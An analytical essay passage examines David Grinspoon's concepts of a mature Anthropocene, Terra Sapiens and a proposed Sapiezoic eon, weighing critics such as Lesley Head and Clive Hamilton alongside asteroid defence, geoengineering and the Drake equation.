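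Grinspoon compares humanity to an infant, and in his Long Now talk he said that people are behaving like "adolescent planet vandals". Since children normally become adults, these comparisons make the mature Anthropocene sound like the natural next step. Others tell the story the same way. For example, a lecture that Antikythera published on how a planet might acquire memory and foresight begins by explaining the bildungsroman, a novel about growing from childhood to adulthood.

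The geographer Lesley Head objected to this kind of history in *The Anthropocene Review* in 2014, before Grinspoon's book came out. She criticised accounts of the Anthropocene that make history look linear and fated, and called for "less fatalistic approaches to the future". Hamilton and Grinevald (2015) go further, arguing that the Anthropocene is a rupture in Earth's history that ends any idea of an advance to a higher stage, including the noosphere. Frank and colleagues, by contrast, build directly on Vernadsky's version of the noosphere.

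Grinspoon has a good answer to the charge of fatalism. In The Washington Post he calls the present "completely unpredictable" and leaves open whether the Anthropocene will be brief or lasting. In the Long Now talk he said only that the planet "could become" Terra Sapiens, and he told Holland that a good Anthropocene might arrive only after a catastrophe. He also warns against "toxic fatalism", so on this point he and Head want much the same thing.

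The 2022 paper also helps Grinspoon's case, because it includes a fall in planetary intelligence, which a story of steady progress would not. In a footnote, he and his co-authors reject any "triumphalist narrative" that puts Western capitalist societies at the top, and say that a mature civilisation may need the wisdom of cultures that globalisation has trampled.

These replies show that humanity may fail to reach the mature Anthropocene, but they still offer no other goal. Grinspoon hopes that people will become "comfortable and proficient as planet-shapers". Someone might reasonably prefer a future in which people shape the planet as little as they can, and the word "mature" makes that preference sound childish before anyone has argued against it. The objection that Grinspoon's history is linear therefore largely stands, even though he doesn't treat the outcome as fated.

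### Unequal responsibility

Head also objects that talk of "humanity" hides who did what. In *The Anthropocene*, a chapter on the promise and pitfalls of the idea, Rob Nixon likewise asks what the geological record will reveal about communities with very unequal power to change the Earth. Rich countries have burned most of the fossil fuels, while many of the people most at risk live in poor ones.

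Grinspoon told Holland that this is "a valid criticism", and that anyone discussing the Anthropocene must recognise that communities differ in their responsibility and in their ability to control their fate. But he thinks it would be wrong to stop talking about the species, because humans collectively are doing unprecedented damage that needs a global response. "We need both perspectives," he said. Frank and colleagues agree that civilisation is highly unequal, and write that the first question to ask about sustainability is "sustainability for whom?"

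That second perspective is hard to find in the theory itself. The formula for γ uses a single figure for emissions per person, so it gives the same result whether everyone emits equally or a tenth of the population emits nearly all of the total. The Anthropocene dilemma likewise refers to a single "we" that has influence but lacks control.

Inequality also matters to the feedback argument, though Grinspoon does not spell out how. A thermostat works because its sensor is connected to the heating. That connection is poor if the people who emit the most suffer the least, because they have less reason to stop the damage than the people who feel it but cannot do much about it. Grinspoon comes close to this point when he tells Holland that human justice and environmental justice are linked, and that people cannot concentrate on global solutions while they are fighting one another and closing their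 borders to refugees. He presents fairness mainly as something that a good Anthropocene should include, but his feedback argument provides a stronger reason for it, because awareness can steady the planet only if it reaches people who have both the power to act and a reason to do so.

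## Terra Sapiens and the proposed Sapiezoic eon

Terra Sapiens is an ideal, not a forecast. In the book extract in The Washington Post, Grinspoon describes a future in which people use their technical skills to improve the survival prospects "not just of humanity but of all life on Earth". Besides repairing the damage of the past two centuries, people on a Wise Earth would protect life from dangers they did not cause, including asteroids and the ageing of the Sun. The Sapiezoic is Grinspoon's name for the eon that would begin if such a planet lasted.

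### Tasks for a Wise Earth

Grinspoon groups the tasks by how soon people will have to do them. In this century, they must level off the population and build energy and farming systems that can support everyone without wrecking the natural world. He writes in Scientific American that people will certainly give up fossil fuels, but that the speed of the change may determine whether climate disruption causes as much suffering as the wars, revolutions and famines of the twentieth century. Population looks like the easier problem. United Nations demographers projected in 2024 that it would peak in the 2080s at about 10.3 billion. Most of the slowdown comes from couples deciding how many children they want, so it is largely an inadvertent change by Grinspoon's definitions, though a welcome one.

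Over the next several hundred to a thousand years, people would need to build a defence against asteroids and comets. An object much smaller than the one that killed the dinosaurs could devastate civilisation.

NASA tested one method on 26 September 2022, when it steered its DART spacecraft into Dimorphos, an asteroid about 150 metres wide that orbits a larger one called Didymos. Neither was a threat to Earth. NASA chose a pair because astronomers could time the smaller asteroid's orbit with telescopes on the ground. The impact shortened that orbit, which had taken 11 hours and 55 minutes, by about 33 minutes. NASA had set 73 seconds as the minimum for success. Most of the push came from rubble that flew off the asteroid and drove it the other way.

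The DART test showed that people can deliberately change an asteroid's motion, an ability that Grinspoon's 1989 thesis had treated as a turning point for a planet. It did not show that they could stop every asteroid, because it changed the speed of Dimorphos by only about 2.7 millimetres per second. A change of that size moves an asteroid some 85 kilometres a year from where it would otherwise have been, or about three times as far if it also alters the time the asteroid takes to orbit the Sun. Even at the faster rate, shifting an asteroid by the radius of the Earth, about 6,400 kilometres, would take around 25 years.

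Astronomers would therefore have to find the asteroid decades in advance, or engineers would have to hit it much harder. A 10-kilometre object would have roughly 300,000 times the volume of Dimorphos. By 2025 surveys had found nearly all the near-Earth asteroids wider than a kilometre, but fewer than half of those wider than 140 metres. Grinspoon also warns that a dark comet could arrive from the outer solar system with little notice, and DART does little to show that we could deflect one in time.

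Over tens of thousands of years, the task would be to prevent ice ages and natural episodes of dangerous warming. Grinspoon calls the period in which civilisation developed a "10,000-year summer" and writes that it will not last "unless we decide it should". People may already have postponed the next ice age by accident. Andrey Ganopolski and colleagues calculated in 2016 that it was probably 50,000 years away even without human emissions, and that emitting 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon would delay it by at least 100,000 years. Humans have already emitted about 700 billion tonnes.

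The last task is to cope with the Sun, which grows brighter as it ages and will eventually boil away the oceans. Grinspoon puts this a few billion years off, though in many climate models it happens in one to two billion. He mentions rejuvenating the Sun, moving Earth to a wider orbit, shading the planet and emigrating to a younger star. Emigration might save civilisation, but it would leave behind most of the life that Terra Sapiens is supposed to protect.

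No one who started the later tasks would live to finish them. Centauri Dreams' *The Starship in our Future* (2016) quotes a passage from the book that compares Earth to a generation ship, a spacecraft whose passengers live and die on the way to a distant star. In some old science-fiction stories, the passengers have forgotten that they are on a ship and must work out where they are going and how to run it. Grinspoon thinks people are in much the same position. He also compares long-term projects to cathedrals, which most of their builders never saw completed. But an asteroid defence has to be running when an asteroid comes, so it can't be neglected for decades as a cathedral can.

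### Geoengineering and its purposes

Preventing an ice age would require geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of Earth's climate. According to the Kirkus review of Grinspoon's book, he uses the term for methods ranging from planting trees to fertilising the oceans and artificial photosynthesis. He considers it "exceedingly risky" to try drastic ways of heating or cooling the planet now as a quick fix for global warming, because people understand so little about the climate. He would leave them to the distant future, when people know far more and when natural climate swings or the ageing Sun have brought the Earth system close to disaster.

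This advice leaves out the case that most worries supporters of geoengineering, in which global warming itself brings the Earth system close to disaster within a century or so. Grinspoon told Space.com that there is "no easy quick fix", but did not say what people should do if an emergency comes before they know enough to intervene safely.

People would also have to keep replacing the reflective particles, which fall out of the stratosphere within a year or two. If they stopped while carbon dioxide was still high, much of the warming the particles had prevented would return within a decade or two. Preventing ice ages might take tens of thousands of years of similar upkeep, far longer than any human institution has lasted.

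Even with a safe method, people would still have to decide how to use it. In the Space.com interview, Grinspoon asks what temperature they should choose for the planet and what extinction rate they should want once they have stopped causing a mass extinction, and he admits that he has no answer. A rate of zero would halt a process that has been part of life for billions of years, but any other rate would mean telling some species, in his words, "you don't get to survive".

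Grinspoon is more confident that people should prevent ice ages if they can, and says this would benefit the biosphere as well as civilisation. The benefit to the biosphere is doubtful, because most species alive today, or their recent ancestors, survived several ice ages, whereas farming has never been through one. Climate swings may also have helped to produce humans. In a passage on Goodreads, Grinspoon describes a colleague's finding that *Australopithecus*, *Paranthropus* and *Homo* all first appeared during periods of erratic climate. When Space.com asked whether a steadier climate could prevent other species from evolving, he replied, "Absolutely." His defence is that people already influence evolution and can only choose whether to do so mindfully.

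### The argument for a fifth eon

Grinspoon bases his case for a new eon on the three boundaries between the existing four, each of which he sees as a change in the relationship between life and the planet. The Archean began when Earth's surface became stable enough for life. Around the start of the Proterozoic, cyanobacteria began to fill the air with oxygen. The Phanerozoic began with the Cambrian explosion, in which complex animals appeared fairly suddenly. This eventually led to intricate nervous systems and learning.

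In his NPR commentary, Grinspoon suggests that a change of similar importance may now be under way, because conscious thought is becoming part of how the planet works. Life has altered Earth for billions of years, but humans are the first geological force to be aware of their effects.

In his Long Now talk, Grinspoon imagined how these changes would look to alien astronomers. They could have noticed oxygen disrupting Earth's atmosphere and, much later, forest fires on its night side, a sign that there were now plants to burn. Today they would see city lights and spacecraft leaving to orbit other planets. This supports his claim that something new has happened. Unlike the oxygen, which has lasted for more than two billion years, the city lights could go out within a few years.

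The pattern is also inexact, and Grinspoon acknowledges that the first two boundaries match the changes in life only "roughly". Nobody knows exactly when life began, and geologists set the start of the Proterozoic at a round 2.5 billion years ago, perhaps 100 million years before oxygen built up in the air. Three rough matches make the comparison reasonable, but they don't establish that every great change in life begins an eon.

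He therefore adds a second condition, that the change must last. In *Scientific American* he asks for hundreds of millions of years or longer. A summary printed with the same article, Grinspoon (2016), in *How Long Will We Last?*, describes the Sapiezoic as "billion-year-scale". If 100 million years were compressed into one year, the time since the 1952 hydrogen bomb test would last about 23 seconds.

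Under this proposal, the Sapiezoic began around now if self-aware management of the planet becomes established and lasts for hundreds of millions of years. The effect of human thought on the planet is already observable, but nobody can yet check how long it will continue. A permanent collapse of civilisation would quickly refute the proposal, while even 10,000 years of success would be too short to confirm it.

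Grinspoon does not always make the condition clear. One heading in the book is "Welcome to the Sapiezoic Eon", as if it had already arrived. He is more careful in a conference abstract, *Cognitive Planetary Transitions* (2019), where he writes that the present "could potentially be regarded" as an eon boundary. In *The Emergence of Planetary Intelligence* (2018), a lecture at Dartmouth College, he describes the task as fitting technology into Earth's natural cycles so that humanity becomes a stabilising influence. He thinks this will take "both technical and spiritual progress", meaning that people must understand themselves well enough to avoid disasters of their own making.

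He also writes that "we" have to endure for that whole time. Mammal species typically last only about a million years, so *Homo sapiens* is very unlikely to still be in charge. The Sapiezoic would need a succession of intelligent beings to take over the work, whether or not they were recognisably human.

Grinspoon leaves open what part machines might play. He calls the possible new eon one of "post-biological evolution", in which "cognitive systems" strongly influence the planet. That term could cover both people and artificial intelligence. The Kirkus reviewer quotes his suggestion that faster, better-connected machines might work "in concert with much more widely connected humans". After the 2017 Long Now talk, someone asked him why people seem to worry more about engineers hacking genetic code than digital code. He replied that perhaps the monsters people can imagine are scarier than those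 they can't. The announcement of his June talk, SXSW London's *Can a Planet be Intelligent?* (2026), presents humanity as the planet's possible manager.

### The lifetimes of civilisations

The survival of civilisations matters just as much in the search for extraterrestrial intelligence, or SETI. In 1961 the astronomer Frank Drake wrote an equation for the number of civilisations in the galaxy that people might detect. Most of its terms combine to give the rate at which such civilisations appear, so it can be shortened to

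N = R × L

where N is the number that exist at one time, R is how many appear each year, and L is their average lifetime in years. Suppose that one appears every 1,000 years, so R is 0.001. If each lasts 500 years, N is 0.5, and the galaxy will often contain none at all. If each lasts 100 million years, N is 100,000.

The average lifetime can hide large differences between civilisations. If 99 in every 100 instead lasted 1,000 years and the other one lasted 100 million, the galaxy would contain about one short-lived civilisation and 1,000 long-lived ones at any time. Almost any civilisation that astronomers found would be one of the rare survivors. Grinspoon suggests a similar split, telling Space.com that some civilisations may make the leap to planetary intelligence and then last a very long time.

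The arithmetic cannot show how long humanity will last, because nobody knows R, and L for Earth is the quantity in question. Grinspoon uses it to make survival a subject for astronomy, since the discovery of even one very old civilisation would prove that a technological species can last.

Early SETI researchers often assumed that advancing civilisations use more and more energy, first a planet's, then a star's and finally a whole galaxy's. Grinspoon calls this the "inevitable expansion fallacy". In passages that Centauri Dreams quotes from the book, he compares such growth to bacteria in a dish, which multiply until they run out of food and then crash. He supposes that lasting civilisations give up the drive to expand before that happens. Their technology might blend into nature so well that people would not notice it, which would help to explain why nobody has found them.

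Grinspoon doesn't claim to know this. One weakness of the explanation is that it requires almost every long-lived civilisation to restrain itself, because a single one that spread across the galaxy might be easy to see. He also proposes that astronomers look for planets that someone has clearly engineered to be more stable. But the better a planet's managers imitated nature, the harder it would be to recognise their work, so a failed search would be only weak evidence against him.

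If astronomers learn to tell such planets apart, Grinspoon expects they may find three kinds of worlds: dead, living and sapient. Earth was dead for at least part of the Hadean and has been a living world since. It is less clearly sapient. Grinspoon told Space.com that life may have begun on Venus and Mars without ever becoming a lasting part of how those planets worked, and that technological intelligence on Earth could fail in the same way. By that standard, Earth is a living world where intelligence has appeared but is not yet established. If it is the only such world, he writes, people's choices will decide the fate of all sentient life in the universe.

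### The dispute over a "good Anthropocene"

Grinspoon's hope that humanity "could be the best thing that ever happened to planet Earth" is open to the charge of making a disaster sound like good news. In *The Theodicy of the "Good Anthropocene"*, the Australian philosopher Clive Hamilton (2015) made that charge against the ecomodernists, a group who believe that technology and economic growth can bring about a "good Anthropocene". He names the ecologist Erle Ellis and the other signatories of *An Ecomodernist Manifesto* but does not mention Grinspoon, so it is unclear how much of his argument applies to Grinspoon.

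A theodicy is an attempt to explain why a good God allows evil, often by arguing that the evil serves a greater good. Hamilton thinks ecomodernism has the same structure, with human progress in the place of God and ecological damage as a painful but useful stage on the way to universal prosperity. He objects that this amounts to telling victims of droughts and floods that their suffering is justified. In a later essay, *Thinking the Anthropocene #3 The hallucination of modernity*, he makes the same complaint about long-termism, the view that people should give great weight to the distant future.

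Grinspoon comes close to this pattern at the end of his NPR commentary, where he contrasts the mass extinction that people are starting to cause with the future extinctions they might prevent. But he does not claim that the first is necessary for the second, or that a good outcome is assured. He rejects that reasoning in the Space.com interview. When asked whether Earth might need its natural cycles of upheaval, he warns that by the same argument, a human-caused mass extinction would be good in the long run. The moral part of Hamilton's charge therefore mostly does not apply to him.

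Hamilton's scientific objection also fits the ecomodernists better than Grinspoon. He accuses them of relying on nature's ability to bounce back, even though the Earth system has left the stable conditions of the Holocene and will not return. He also says they deny that the planet limits growth. Grinspoon insists that people live on "a finite world", and in the passages on Centauri Dreams he wants them to shed inherited habits that have become liabilities, including the urge to expand.

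Hamilton's doubts about control are harder for Grinspoon to answer. Hamilton argues that people will never fully understand the forces they have unleashed, and will be even less able to regulate them. Grinspoon treats ignorance as a reason to wait and learn. But if some of that ignorance is permanent, waiting will not make it safe to run the climate, and a Sapiezoic Earth would depend on people running it for longer than mammals have existed. The ozone treaty and DART do little to settle this, because both dealt with much simpler problems than the whole climate.

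The Kirkus reviewer found Grinspoon's optimism "refreshing" but thought his book often read like "an overblown Wired article". The reviewer also questioned his line "We didn't ask for this", arguing that people did ask for cheap petrol and mass-produced goods. In *Planet in Denial*, a profile for Brown University's alumni magazine, Salit (2017) calls Grinspoon "irrepressibly optimistic" and reports that he acknowledges some people find the whole idea of the Anthropocene "arrogant" and "narcissistic".

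Salit reports that Grinspoon answers these critics by saying people may need to shed the delusion that they can avoid responsibility for "in some way, running this planet". He has a point, because people don't lose their influence by ignoring it. But they can take responsibility for a planet without running it. Someone who has damaged a forest, for example, may have a duty to repair it and then do best to leave it alone. Grinspoon's emphasis on restraint allows for this in the near term, but his plans for ice ages and the Sun do not.

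Grinspoon is less fair to pessimists. In a passage from the book quoted on his website, he calls spreading messages of doom "a form of inactivism" and misanthropic talk "just as dangerous as emitting CO2 into the air" (Grinspoon 2017). Such talk may well discourage people from acting, but he gives no evidence in that passage that it does comparable harm. His objection also doesn't apply to Hamilton, who is gloomy about the future but doesn't tell people to give up.

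The two men agree on more than their tone suggests. Hamilton writes in the later essay that no untouched nature remains for people to restore, and that they should ask "what kind of entangled Earth-human system we should aim to compose". This is close to Grinspoon's own view. They differ over how far people will ever be able to steer that system, but this does not affect the most urgent task of this century, which is to stop burning fossil fuels, because people can do that without first learning to control the climate.
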